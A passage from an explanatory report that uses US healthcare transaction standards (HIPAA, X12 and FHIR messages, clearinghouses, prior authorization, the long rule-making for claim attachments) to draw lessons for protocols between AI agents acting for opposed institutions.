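# Protocols for AI agents representing opposing institutions: lessons from healthcare transaction standards

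## Insurers, providers and the software that deals for them

Medical care in the United States usually involves two organisations with opposing financial interests. The provider (a hospital, clinic or physician's practice) delivers the care and bills for it. The insurer, which US sources also call the payer or health plan, decides whether to approve the bill and, if it does, pays most of it. This process is largely computerised. The provider's software sends a coded request for payment, called a claim, the insurer's software checks it against the insurer's rules, and the insurer then pays or refuses. In 1996 Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which led to compulsory formats for these messages. The first compulsory format for claims took effect in October 2003.

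People and companies are starting to hand such dealings to AI agents, which can write their own messages and make some of the decisions. Someone has to settle what two agents may tell each other, who checks it, and what happens when one side exploits the rules. The American healthcare industry has had to answer earlier versions of these questions, with mixed results.

### Who pays whom

Americans spent $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, or 18% of the country's economic output, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). Private insurance paid 31% of the total. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for most people aged 65 and over and some younger people with permanent disabilities (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Health Care Coverage and Spending*), paid 21%. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low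 incomes, paid 18%. Patients paid only 11% out of pocket, so a provider's income depends mostly on what insurers agree to pay.

Most Americans get their health insurance through a job, and employers buy it in one of two ways, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described in *United States v. UnitedHealth Group* (2022). Under a fully insured plan, the employer pays a premium and the insurer bears the medical costs. Under a self-funded plan, which large firms usually choose, the employer bears the medical costs and pays the insurer a fee to administer the plan. When the insurer denies a claim under a self-funded plan, the employer keeps the money saved.

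A claim is a provider's coded request to be paid for care it has given. The insurer works out how much it owes, if anything, and replies with a remittance advice, a message that lists what it paid, what it did not pay and why. A denial is a refusal to pay all or part of a claim.

Some treatments require prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval that a provider must obtain before giving the care. If a provider asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, the insurer might approve 12 and ask for more evidence about the other six. That example comes from *Administrative AI* (2026), the report of a closed workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology firms and federal agencies. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization saves up to 5% of medical and drug spending. Insurers disagree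 about where to apply it. More than 5,000 procedure codes need authorization from at least one of four large insurers, but only 3% of those codes need it from all four.

The conflict over payment starts with the medical record. The codes that determine what a provider can bill depend on what the clinician wrote down, so the provider has a reason to document everything that might support a higher payment. The insurer has a reason to look for codes that the record does not justify. Its main tool is claims editing, software that checks every incoming claim against a set of rules ("edits") and returns a result within milliseconds. Some edits, such as the check for duplicate claims, are common to the whole industry. Others are specific to an insurer, which treats them as proprietary because they reflect its strategy for holding down costs. A provider may therefore be writing claims to satisfy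 rules it cannot fully see, which can cause problems even when both sides are honest.

The two sides mostly agree on what the paperwork costs. According to estimates in PHTI's report, each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30, or $60–80 in total. The District Court cited estimates that a manual claim can cost an insurer more than ten times as much as an electronic one. CAQH (2025), an industry body that surveys insurers and providers, estimated that electronic administration saved the medical and dental industries $258 billion in a year and that further automation could save another $21 billion. CAQH has a stake in the answer because it also writes some of the rules for these exchanges, but it is hard to doubt that automation saves money.

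This common interest has a limit. A tedious form costs the insurer money to process, but it may also discourage a provider from requesting an expensive treatment. An insurer could rationally want ordinary claims to be cheap to process but authorization requests to stay somewhat tedious.

### Clearinghouses

Most providers send their messages to insurers through a clearinghouse, a company that translates messages from one format to another and routes them. Under the legal definition, which NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) reprints in its glossary, a company is a clearinghouse if it converts nonstandard information into a standard transaction, or a standard transaction into whatever form the receiver's system needs. A small clinic with old software can therefore comply with the law without replacing the software. In 2021, when 97% of medical claims were sent electronically,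 95% of providers and 99% of insurers used clearinghouses.

Both ends of a transaction have to connect to the same clearinghouse, but no clearinghouse connects directly to everyone. A claim may therefore go from a practice to a vendor that submits claims for many practices, then from one clearinghouse to another, and finally through a gateway that merges traffic from several clearinghouses into a single stream for the insurer.

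A company in that position sees the diagnosis, the services and the amount billed before the insurer makes its decision. Data from after the decision can include the terms of the contract between provider and insurer, and the insurer's edits. In 2021 UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest commercial health insurer, agreed to buy Change Healthcare, the largest clearinghouse, and the Justice Department sued to stop it. The department said that about half of all Americans' health insurance claims passed through Change each year, and that United would be able to use its rivals' sensitive data for its own ends. United adopted a firewall policy and arranged to sell Change's claims-editing business. The court found that the government had not proved the merger was likely to lessen competition substantially, and the purchase went through.

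A different danger materialised first, when a ransomware gang broke into Change's systems in February 2024 and the company took them offline. Many hospitals, physicians and pharmacies could then neither submit claims nor receive payments, according to the Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury. Change had exclusivity clauses in its contracts with more than a third of its clients, and some insurers could take in claims automatically only through Change, so the outage also hit providers who used a competing clearinghouse. When two adversaries rely on one intermediary, both are exposed if it fails. In this case smaller providers suffered most because they had little cash in reserve.

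### Whom HIPAA binds

The message formats come from the "administrative simplification" provisions of HIPAA, a law best known for medical privacy. CMS enforces these provisions. The U.S. Code's *General requirements for adoption of standards* applies them to health plans, clearinghouses, and providers who send health information electronically in connection with one of the listed transactions. It says the aim is to reduce the administrative cost of providing and paying for care. CMS's *Are You a Covered Entity?* counts employers' plans, Medicare, Medicaid and the military and veterans' programmes as health plans, alongside insurance companies.

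Insurers have stricter duties than providers. A provider that sticks to paper stays outside these rules. An insurer cannot opt out this way, because under the U.S. Code's *Requirements* it may not refuse or delay a listed transaction that anyone wants to conduct in the standard form. Under the eCFR's *Administrative Requirements* (the eCFR is the online edition of the federal regulations), an insurer also may not reject a standard message because it contains data the insurer has no use for, or offer providers an incentive to type their data directly into its own system instead. The two sides can sign private agreements about how they will exchange messages, but those agreements may not add data fields or change what an existing field means, apart from narrow exceptions for other laws and for fraud. Without this limit, a large insurer could create its own version of the standard and make its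 trading partners use it.

These rules govern the form of the exchange. An insurer must accept a claim in the standard format, but these rules don't prevent it from denying the claim.

The rules also don't directly cover many of the firms that build the software. When commenters asked the federal health department to cover the companies that manage drug benefits, the department replied that the statute limited its jurisdiction to the three kinds of body above. (Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's compilation, reproduces the exchange.) CMS's *Enforcement and Compliance* page lists software vendors only among the groups that the agency educates. A firm that conducts transactions for a provider or an insurer is bound indirectly, because its client must require it to comply. The same presumably applies to a company whose AI system files claims for a hospital.

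### Three kinds of machine dealing

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act towards a goal with limited human direction. Its principal is the person or institution it acts for, and the counterparty is whoever is on the other side.

Most AI assistants deal only with the user and try to help them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that helping whoever is speaking is exactly the wrong behavior when the agent represents somebody else. In their example, a woman selling a used car tells her agent in confidence that she would accept $12,000. The buyer then asks the agent for the lowest price she would take, and if the agent answers helpfully, it costs her money. Pine AI, where Li works, already offers an agent that negotiates bills by phone for its customers.

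According to Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, the customer of such a service hands over the authority to bind them, their private information and a stake in the outcome. The counterparty also takes a risk, because it has to rely on what the agent tells it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that third parties would stop wanting to deal with agents at all if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones.

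"Machines dealing for opposed parties" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them may tell us little about another.

The simplest arrangement is two programs exchanging fixed messages. A provider's system sends a query about whether a patient has insurance, and the insurer's system looks up the answer and returns it in a set format. Rules that people wrote in advance determine what each program sends. Most HIPAA traffic works this way and needs no AI.

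When two agents decide cases, the terms (the insurance policy, the medical criteria, the price) are already set, and the open question is whether the patient's situation meets them. The provider's AI might draft the argument that a treatment is necessary, while the insurer's AI sorts the request and advises on the decision. American providers and insurers have both begun to work this way. Their messages may still follow the standard format, but they now include arguments and selective evidence, and checking the format cannot show whether an argument is sound.

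When two agents bargain over a price or a settlement, the outcome is whatever both sides will accept, rather than an answer they can look up in a policy. Each side usually wants to hide its reservation value, which is negotiation researchers' term for the worst deal the principal would still take. Liu's tests of bargaining agents include disputes with insurers and hospital billing offices, where the agent has to win concessions without revealing this value. Hospitals and insurers also bargain over the payment rates in their contracts.

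Healthcare has more than two decades of experience with compulsory fixed-message exchange, a few years with AI in case decisions, and almost none with agents bargaining with each other. Its lessons about formats and enforcement are therefore much better supported than anything it can suggest about negotiation.

### Healthcare as a precedent

The record is worth studying because the parties are adversaries who cannot easily walk away. A shopper who distrusts a seller can go elsewhere, but a hospital that distrusts UnitedHealthcare faces an insurer that covers about 50 million people, many of whom will need treatment regardless. The insurer needs hospitals and doctors in its network to have a product to sell. So they keep exchanging messages, even with counterparties they suspect of overbilling or underpaying. CAQH put the volume at 68.8 billion medical transactions in its 2025 survey, up 10%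 from the year before. At that scale, small ambiguities in a rule become expensive, and somebody will find the loopholes.

Unlike voluntary technical standards, the law forbids insurers to refuse a standard transaction, so the record includes reluctant participants as well as enthusiasts. Any protocol for opposed AI agents would also have to cope with reluctant participants.

This evidence warrants caution because it comes from one country, and an unusual one. PHTI notes that the cost per healthcare bill in the United States far exceeds that of peer nations, and blames payment rules and documentation requirements that differ from insurer to insurer. When a standard falls short of expectations in that setting, it is hard to tell how much is due to the standard and how much to the complicated rules around it.

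Healthcare is also far more regulated than most settings where AI agents will deal with each other. The federal government issues each provider a ten-digit identifier, so an insurer's computer can identify the hospital or doctor named in a message. Regulations fix the codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. An agent that contacts a landlord or a car dealer has no such registry or agreed vocabulary. Anyone designing a protocol for the wider economy would have to create both or do without them, and healthcare offers little evidence on how well standards work without them.

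The regulations define a claim as a request from a provider to a health plan, and an authorization as a request and response between the same two. The patient is the subject of both messages but not a party to either. The patient still has to wait while the authorization goes back and forth, and may owe whatever the insurer declines to pay. Even a dispute that providers win can later raise patients' premiums. If each side has an AI agent, the hospital's agent answers to the hospital and the insurer's agent to the insurer (or to the employer behind it). Both agents could serve their principals faithfully, at low cost and in full compliance with the format, and still leave the patient worse off.

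## How a prior authorization request and a claim travel as messages

Dana Reyes, a fictional patient, has had low back pain for eight weeks. The pain now runs down one leg, and six weeks of physical therapy have not helped. A doctor at Elm Street Orthopedics, a clinic with its own scanner, wants an MRI of the lower spine. Reyes's insurer, Northfield Health, requires prior authorization for this scan and grants it only to patients who have tried six weeks of physical therapy or a similar treatment. The clinic, insurer and prices are also fictional, but real clinics and insurers exchange the same kinds of message.

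Most of these messages use formats from X12, a standards body that numbers its formats. An X12 message is one long string of text divided into segments. Each segment starts with a short label and ends in a tilde, with asterisks between the data fields. Software identifies a field by its position, so an empty field in the middle of a segment still needs its asterisk. An implementation guide sets the rules for a particular task, such as which fields are required and which codes they may contain.

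### Checking coverage

Before the appointment, the clinic's software sends Northfield a 270, the X12 eligibility inquiry, and Northfield's software returns a 271. The sample parties in X12's *Health Care Eligibility Benefit Inquiry and Response* have identification numbers for the insurer and the clinic, and a member number, date of birth, sex and group number for the patient. In X12's *Response to a Generic Request by a Physician*, the insurer confirms that coverage is active, when it began and which benefits it includes. Reyes's 271 also shows that $200 of the annual deductible remains. (The deductible is what a patient pays each year before the insurer starts to contribute.)

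If the clinic mistypes the member number, Northfield may not find a matching member. It then returns a 271 with an AAA segment containing a code for the problem, and the clinic can correct the number and try again.

After confirming that the patient's coverage is active, the clinic still has to find out whether the MRI needs authorization. In a rule proposed in April 2026, CMS treats that question as part of the eligibility transaction. But it also cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which 61% of physicians found it difficult to tell whether a medical service needed authorization. The clinic's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts, usually has only a static list of requirements. In the same survey, 30% of physicians said the authorization information in their EHR was rarely or never accurate.

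### Requesting approval

The clinic requests authorization with a 278. CMS understands that providers and insurers typically exchange these requests directly, without the clearinghouses that handle most claims. Without the routing lines, names and dates, the request and Northfield's replies look like this:

| Sender | Segment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | `UM*HS*I*62*11:B~` | Initial request (I) for review of a health service (HS), an MRI or CT scan (62), in a doctor's office (11) |
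| Clinic | `HI*ABK:M5416~` | Main diagnosis M54.16, a nerve root problem in the lower back |
| Clinic | `PWK*M1*EL***AC*ELM0302~` | Medical records will follow electronically under control number ELM0302 |
| Clinic | `SV1*HC:72148**UN*1~` | One MRI of the lower spine without contrast dye (72148) |
| Northfield, first reply | `HCR*A4**0U~` | Decision pending (A4), with a reason code |
| Northfield, second reply | `HCR*A1*NF88213~` | Approved in full (A1), certification number NF88213 |

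The clinic's coded lines show Reyes's diagnosis and what the doctor wants to do, but they include nothing about physical therapy. The evidence that Reyes meets Northfield's rule is in the therapist's notes, so Northfield "pends" the request (postpones its decision) and waits for the notes.

In Medicare, one prior authorization request can produce several messages. Under CMS's *Electronic Submission of Medical Documentation (esMD) X12N 278 Companion Guide* (2026), the first reply goes out within 20 seconds and reads "Request accepted; awaiting supporting documentation". If no documents arrive, Medicare's system sends a reminder and eventually cancels the request. If they arrive, the system confirms that the reviewer has them, and a later message reports the decision.

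X12's 275 message can carry the documents, but HIPAA does not require it for prior authorization, so a clinic may fax them or upload them to the insurer's website instead. In Medicare's system, the control number on the 275 must match the one on the 278 request. If a clerk gets a digit wrong, the insurer could receive the documents but not link them to the right request.

The insurer can also approve something other than what the provider requested. In X12's *Response to the Admission Request for Review*, a surgeon wants to perform a heart bypass and keep the patient in hospital for seven days. The insurer approves the operation in full (A1) but only five days in hospital, which it marks as a modification (A6). It repeats the details of the request in its reply so both sides can see exactly what it approved.

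Even with these codes, insurers can report the same decision differently. HL7, another standards body, surveyed insurers while writing a newer set of formats and found that some marked the original item as modified, while others marked it as denied and added the approved version as a separate item. A clinic that counts denials by code would therefore record a partial approval from one insurer and a refusal from another for the same decision.

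### Submitting the claim

The clinic scans Reyes and sends Northfield the claim, a message called an 837. It identifies Reyes and the clinic and gives the diagnosis, the date, and a code and charge for each service. The clinic bills $1,400 for the scan and $250 for turning it into three-dimensional images, which the doctor decided on later and the authorization did not mention.

The certification number from the 278 should go on the claim so that Northfield can match the claim to the authorization. The 837 has a slot for it, but Stedi, which sells software for handling X12 messages, lists that slot as optional. The format can't make the number required because many services need no authorization. A claim without it can therefore pass every format check and still fail under Northfield's policy.

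Northfield's software checks the form of the message before anyone considers whether to pay. A fault in the outer envelope produces a short error message called a TA1. A Medicare contractor, for instance, can return one under CMS's checks if the version field contains anything other than "00501". A fault in the claim's structure produces a different acknowledgement, the 999. Neither is a denial, because the insurer has not yet decided on the claim, but the clinic has to fix the error before it can be paid.

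Some mistakes pass these checks because the data are well formed but wrong. In X12's *Claim submitted with incorrect subscriber as patient and incorrect ID*, a provider names Mabel Cable as the insured person and Marvin Masters as the patient. But Masters has his own coverage, under a member number that differs from Cable's in the last digit. Only a comparison with the insurer's membership records can reveal the error.

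### Checking on the claim and sending records

If two weeks pass without payment, the clinic can send a 276 to ask about the claim. The clinic identifies the claim by details such as the patient, the date, the amount and any number Northfield assigned. Northfield replies with a 277, whose codes indicate whether it has received the claim, is still processing it, or has decided to pay or deny it. Northfield may also find no matching claim, perhaps because the claim never got past a clearinghouse. The exchange can save a phone call, but the clinic can't learn from an "in process" reply when it will be paid.

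Northfield may also want to see medical records, such as clinical notes, laboratory results or images, before it pays. It can specify the documents it needs in another version of the 277, and the clinic can return them in a 275. Both messages contain a control number so that Northfield can match the records to the claim. Providers have traditionally sent such records by fax or mail, but CMS has made the electronic formats compulsory for claims from May 2028. The standard messages deliver the records, but a person or software still has to review them and decide whether they justify the claim.

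### Explaining the payment

Northfield reports its decision in an 835, the format for a remittance advice. The clinic charged $1,400 for the scan, but its contract with Northfield sets the price at $620. Reyes owes the remaining $200 of the deductible and 20% of the other $420, or $84. Northfield pays the last $336. It pays nothing for the three-dimensional images, because the clinic had no authorization for them.

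| Service | Billed | Contractual reduction | Denied | Reyes owes | Northfield pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scan (72148) | $1,400 | $780 (CO 45) | $0 | $200 (PR 1) + $84 (PR 2) | $336 |
| 3D images (76377) | $250 | $0 | $250 (CO 197) | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,650 | $780 | $250 | $284 | $336 |

The codes in brackets explain each amount Northfield did not pay. The letters determine who bears the cost. CO (contractual obligation) means the clinic must write the amount off, and PR (patient responsibility) means the clinic can bill Reyes. The number gives the reason: 45 for a charge above the agreed price, 1 for the deductible, 2 for the patient's percentage share and 197 for a missing authorization. If Northfield had put PR before 197, the clinic could have billed Reyes $250.

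The contractual reduction appears in the message as `CAS*CO*45*780~`. The billed amount minus all the adjustments must equal the payment, so the clinic's software can check the arithmetic and update Reyes's account automatically. It can do this even when the reason code is too vague to help the clinic fix the problem.

The money often travels separately from the 835 message. In X12's *Dollars and Data Sent Separately*, an insurer sends a medical center $1,100 through the banking system to settle two patients' claims, $500 for one and $600 for the other. The 835 shows how the insurer calculated each amount, and a trace number lets the medical center match the message to the deposit. If the trace number is missing or wrong, the medical center has to work out which claims the payment covers.

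### The same request in FHIR

With X12, Elm Street has to prepare a request, send it and wait to find out what was missing. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's newer standard, lets the two sides' systems query each other over the web while the doctor is still working on the order. CMS has proposed replacing the 278 with FHIR for prior authorization, while leaving claims and payments in X12. The proposal relies on three implementation guides from HL7's Da Vinci Project. They cover how to find out whether the scan needs approval and what evidence the insurer wants, and how to submit the request and receive a decision.

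The first step begins when Reyes's doctor enters the MRI order. The EHR sends the order and Reyes's coverage details to Northfield in the background. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD) gives a similar example, in which a doctor orders a head CT for a patient with severe new headaches. Within a few seconds, the insurer's server replies that the scan needs authorization, lists the required documents and provides a link to the form. The server can also use a temporary access token to look for more information in the patient's chart, although the clinic's system controls how much the server can access.

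Northfield has to choose its answers from short lists. According to HL7, the service can be covered, not covered, conditional or indeterminate, and authorization can be unnecessary, necessary or already satisfied, among other options. An answer of "satisfied" must include an authorization number. If Northfield's server finds the six weeks of physical therapy in Reyes's chart, it could approve the scan at this point, and the clinic wouldn't need to submit a request. The formal validation rules require the insurer to give a reason for answering "indeterminate" but not for answering "not covered".

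A CRD answer is valid only at the moment the insurer gives it. If Reyes's policy ends the next day, the clinic cannot rely on the earlier reply. A quick answer could still prevent a lot of unnecessary work. In the Da Vinci Project's test of the guides, providers learned from 84% of the immediate replies that the treatment needed no authorization.

Suppose Northfield does require a full request. Its server then sends a questionnaire, following HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to Documentation Templates and Rules (DTR). The EHR fills in what it can from Reyes's chart, such as the diagnosis and the dates of the therapy sessions, and the doctor or an assistant answers the rest. One question might be whether Reyes has tried physical therapy, with a follow-up about the number of weeks only if the answer is yes.

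DTR allows two kinds of questionnaire. A standard questionnaire arrives complete, with every possible question and the logic that determines which ones appear. Northfield sees none of the answers until the clinic submits them. An adaptive questionnaire arrives a question or two at a time, and Northfield's software selects the next questions. Northfield receives the answers as the clinic enters them, although there are limits on how it can use them.

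This choice affects how much each side learns about the other. A clinic can read a standard questionnaire in advance, see which answers lead to further questions and prepare its records accordingly. Insurers could also share standard questionnaires with each other, which would make their demands more consistent. An adaptive questionnaire lets the insurer use more complicated rules and draw on its own data about the patient, but the clinic sees only the questions that come up in each case.

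When the form is complete, the EHR bundles the request with the questionnaire answers and any supporting records, as described in HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG*. Staff can review the bundle and withhold information before the clinic submits it, or turn this review off. HIPAA still prescribes the 278, so an intermediary normally translates the bundle into X12 for the insurer and translates the reply back. Since 2024 the government has chosen not to penalise providers and insurers that use FHIR instead. HL7 recommends that the user see a reply within 15 seconds.

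That reply may leave the request undecided, or "pended". HL7 reports that the overwhelming majority of real-time replies currently do, largely because the insurer needs more documents. Insurers that lead in automation told HL7 they could decide up to 80% of requests in real time. The DTR questionnaire should help by supplying the evidence at the start. If Northfield still needs a nurse to read the therapist's notes, it pends the request and notifies the clinic's system when the status changes. PAS also requires all insurers to report modified approvals in the same way, linking what the provider requested to what the insurer approved. The clinic should therefore no longer have to guess whether a "denial" was really a smaller approval.

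The Da Vinci Project's test suggests that these changes save a good deal of time. Providers spent an average of 5 to 6 minutes on each request with FHIR. In a separate industry survey, they reported 10 minutes with a fully electronic 278, 16 minutes on an insurer's website and 24 minutes by phone, fax or email. Decisions also came faster. For one operation on the uterus, insurers approved 75% of requests within five days through a website combined with the 278, and within five minutes through FHIR. For a type of radiation therapy, the time to approve 90% of requests fell from 49 days to 11. The project was testing its own guides, so ordinary clinics may see smaller gains, but the reductions are large enough that I expect much of the benefit to remain.

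### At the pharmacy counter

Reyes's doctor also prescribes a drug for the nerve pain. Retail pharmacies use standards from a different body, the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP). They usually deal with a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs drug coverage for the insurer. The doctor's software can check the drug coverage before the doctor prescribes. In Surescripts' *Eligibility Request and Response Message Examples*, the inquiry goes to Surescripts, a network that identifies the patient, forwards the inquiry to the benefit manager and returns the answer.

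The pharmacy submits its claim before handing over the drug. The claim contains Reyes's member number, a code for the exact product, the quantity and the number of days the supply should last. Within seconds, the benefit manager's software either accepts the claim and returns the amount Reyes owes, or rejects it with a code for the reason, such as that the plan doesn't cover the drug or that it is too soon for a refill. The pharmacist can correct an error and resend the claim while Reyes waits.

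The speed comes largely from the kind of decision involved. A computer can check a product code and a quantity against a list of covered drugs, but an MRI code doesn't show whether the patient has had six weeks of physical therapy. Timing also matters, because a pharmacy can hold the drug until it knows who will pay, whereas the clinic sends its claim after doing the scan.

Drugs that need prior authorization lose much of this advantage. The benefit manager still answers within seconds, but with a rejection coded "prior authorization required". The prescriber then has to submit clinical information through a separate process, for which NCPDP has another standard, and Reyes may have to come back another day.

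### The decision behind the message

Suppose another insurer covers the same MRI after two weeks of pain, with no physical therapy. Elm Street could send both insurers identical requests for a patient who has never seen a therapist. One could return A1 (approval) and the other A3 (refusal), and both replies would comply with the standard, because X12 defines only the codes and each insurer decides how much therapy to require.

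The Da Vinci test offers some evidence that better messages don't change these decisions much. Insurers fully approved 71% of requests with FHIR, compared with 46% with the website and the 278. Nearly all of the difference came from a drop, from 45% to 20%, in requests that one side had voided because they were duplicates, cancelled or contained faulty data. Insurers denied 8% of requests under both systems. But denials fell from about 15% to 10% of the requests that reached a decision, so the comparison doesn't prove that the insurers' standards stayed the same. It does fit CMS's explanation that many of the voided requests deserved approval and had failed for procedural reasons.

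FHIR questionnaires reveal something about an insurer's criteria. If Northfield asks how many weeks of therapy Reyes has had, the clinic can guess that the number matters, but it may not learn that the threshold is six. HL7 requires insurers to disclose the text of the questions and the permitted answers. It also says adaptive forms may be "a helpful mechanism to conceal logic rules" for insurers that license their decision rules from other companies.

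A shared format can therefore define what the two sides can say to each other without setting the criteria for approval. If two AI agents exchanged correctly formatted messages about Reyes's scan, the insurer's agent could still decide how much physical therapy was enough, unless a law, a contract or some other rule settled it.

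## How the standards were negotiated

Northfield and Elm Street can exchange these messages because insurers and providers settled on most of the formats years earlier. Both sides wanted common formats, since every private format meant more software to buy and maintain. Choosing the common formats was harder, because a format also determines which side does the work.

### A game with two good outcomes

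Northfield wants the physical therapy notes before it approves Dana Reyes's MRI. With a coded format, Elm Street's staff would enter the facts in labelled fields and Northfield's software would read them. With a scanned format, Elm Street would send pictures of the pages and Northfield would pay a nurse to read them. Suppose both now rely on fax, and each must buy a new system without knowing which the other will choose. The table uses invented figures to show how much each would save per year, in millions of dollars.

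| | Elm Street buys coded | Elm Street buys scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield buys coded | Northfield 3, Elm Street 1 | Both 0 |
| Northfield buys scanned | Both 0 | Northfield 1, Elm Street 3 |

Each side would rather use either common format than have none, but prefers the one that leaves most of the work to the other side. Game theorists call this a "battle of the sexes". Once both sides have adopted the same format, neither gains by switching alone, so either format would last.

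Agreeing on a system is difficult. If both sides hold out for their favourite, they save nothing. In the game's third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, picking its favourite three times out of four, so the systems match only three times in eight. Neither side has a reason to change its odds, because it expects to save $0.75 million whichever system it buys. That is less than the $1 million it would save by agreeing to the other side's favourite.

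A regulator can break the deadlock by choosing either format, which would give both sides a reason to comply. But each side will first lobby for the format it prefers, and one may benefit from delay. Suppose slow paperwork discourages enough requests to save Northfield $2 million a year while faxing continues. Northfield would still prefer the coded format to faxing, but it would rather keep faxing than accept scanned pages. Once a standard exists, Northfield could no longer insist on faxes, because HIPAA bars insurers from refusing a standard transaction. Until then, anyone who benefits from faxes can find fault with each proposal.

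### From the statute to the compliance date

The 1996 law required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department, to adopt standards for nine transactions. CMS lists them as claims, claims attachments, plan enrollment, eligibility, payment and remittance advice, premium payments, first reports of injury, claim status, and referrals and authorizations. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added electronic funds transfers.

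HHS normally starts with a format from an accredited standards body, so the bargaining begins inside those bodies. X12 wrote most of the formats, NCPDP wrote those for retail pharmacies, and HL7 works mainly on clinical data. Anyone can join X12 or HL7. At X12, volunteers draft a format and publish it for comment. A majority of the insurance subcommittee's voting members and X12's executive committee must then approve it. At HL7, all members can vote on a draft, and so can outsiders who pay a fee. Its technical committees then vote on recommendations, which need a two-thirds majority. The law also requires the standards bodies to consult four industry groups, including the American Dental Association and the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI).

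The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS) then holds hearings and advises HHS by letter whether the format is ready. The statute requires HHS to rely on the committee's recommendations, although HHS doesn't always follow them. HHS next publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and answers them in a final rule. Most organisations have at most 24 months to comply with a new standard. For a change to an existing standard, HHS sets the date but must allow at least 180 days.

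A format leaves some practical questions open, such as how quickly the other side must reply. The 2010 law therefore requires a single set of operating rules for each transaction. CAQH CORE, the part of CAQH that writes such rules, has produced some for authorization, but HHS has never adopted them. CMS understands that hardly anyone uses the rules for real-time replies.

Updating a standard takes another round of rule-making. HHS adopted version 4010 of the X12 formats in 2000 and version 5010 in 2009, with compliance due in 2012. Version 5010 is still the standard for authorization requests. Between 2020 and 2026, HL7 published seven versions of PAS, its guide for submitting those requests. HHS now proposes to let organisations install HL7's technical corrections without a new rule, so they could move from version 2.2.1 to 2.2.2, but version 2.3.0 would still need rule-making.

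This procedure makes new formats hard to test, because HHS wants evidence that a format works before adopting it, but insurers and providers must meanwhile use the old one. Since 2000, organisations have been able to ask HHS for an exception to test an alternative. HL7's Da Vinci Project obtained one in April 2021 to test FHIR formats for prior authorization, and reported its results in June 2024. HHS proposed to adopt the formats in April 2026.

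### Thirty years of attachments

An attachment is evidence that supports a claim, such as clinical notes or an X-ray. The 1996 law required a standard for sending attachments electronically, but HHS did not include one in the first eight transaction standards it adopted in 2000.

In September 2005, HHS proposed a standard for a few kinds of record, including ambulance services, emergency department reports, laboratory results and rehabilitation. According to CMS, commenters persuaded HHS that the technology was immature and that the industry was not ready to exchange clinical data electronically. HHS never finalized the proposal.

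Congress tried again in 2010 with the Affordable Care Act, which gave HHS until January 2014 to adopt an attachment standard that would take effect by January 2016. In March 2012 NCVHS advised that it was still too early to recommend one. By June 2013 the committee was ready to recommend some initial standards, and it reported an industry consensus that they should cover more than claims. The committee wanted the same approach for other uses, such as authorization requests, referrals and audits. HHS did not adopt a standard by the January 2014 deadline.

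In 2016 NCVHS told HHS that updated formats were ready and that witnesses had unanimously said the industry was eager for them. CAQH CORE reported in 2019 that insurers, providers and software companies were still waiting for direction. When CMS asked that year for ideas on reducing paperwork, insurers and physicians' groups were among those that urged it to move faster. This suggests that, at least by 2019, insurers were not holding up the standard because they preferred fax.

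HHS published its second proposal in December 2022, more than six years after the committee's unanimous testimony. It covered attachments to claims and to authorization requests. In March 2023 HHS corrected errors in the draft and extended the comment period from 90 to 120 days. It received more than 120 comments. The final rule appeared on March 24, 2026, but it covered only attachments to claims. Insurers and providers must comply by May 26, 2028, almost 32 years after Congress first asked for a standard.

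The rule uses X12 messages to request and carry the evidence, and HL7 formats for the documents. HL7's format is something of a compromise between the two in the payoff example. A coded header gives the type of document, the patient, the provider and the date, so that the insurer's software can file it automatically. The body can be structured text or a scanned page, so Elm Street can keep sending pictures of the therapist's notes, and Northfield still needs a person or software to read them. The rule also adopts an HL7 guide to digital signatures and the delegation of rights for these attachments.

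HHS estimates that the rule will save the industry $782 million a year and cost it $478 million. X12, whose formats the rule adopted, was pleased with it and said that organisations waiting for a mandate could now proceed.

HHS also kept the rule's scope narrow. One commenter asked it to stop insurers from demanding more documents after they had received the first set. Another feared that a broad definition of attachments would let insurers ask small pediatric practices for paperwork on routine vaccines and check-ups. HHS replied that HIPAA transaction standards govern the format of the exchange, not how much evidence an insurer may require. It also excluded attachments for appeals, which will need a separate rule. Insurers would probably have fought harder against a rule that limited what they could ask for. Leaving that out made the format easier to accept but less useful to the providers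 who had complained.

### Why authorization dropped out

Authorization requests needed attachments at least as much as claims did. But most commenters on this half of the proposal opposed it, for several reasons that HHS found persuasive.

- Insurers had not agreed on which pieces of data an authorization request should contain, and their procedures for reviewing requests varied widely.
- The industry had never fully adopted the 278 request, to which the attachments would belong. Earlier attempts to build on it had failed, and commenters described the proposed new version as untested.
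- The X12 formats could not carry FHIR questionnaires, which many commenters expected to use instead.
- CMS had proposed a separate rule that would require many insurers to build FHIR systems for authorization. Software companies would have had to satisfy two conflicting sets of requirements.

The two proposals appeared in the Federal Register eight days apart, on December 13 and December 21, 2022. In effect, one department was asking the industry to invest in both FHIR and new X12 formats for the same task.

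Some commenters pointed out that the 278 may have failed because it had no attachment standard. If an insurer needs the therapist's notes and the clinic has to fax them anyway, sending the first message electronically saves little. HHS accepted that this could be part of the explanation but did not think a new mandate would fix the other problems. That seems right, because by 2022 many organisations were already preparing for FHIR and had little reason to pay for another X12 format in the meantime.

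### The 2024 rule

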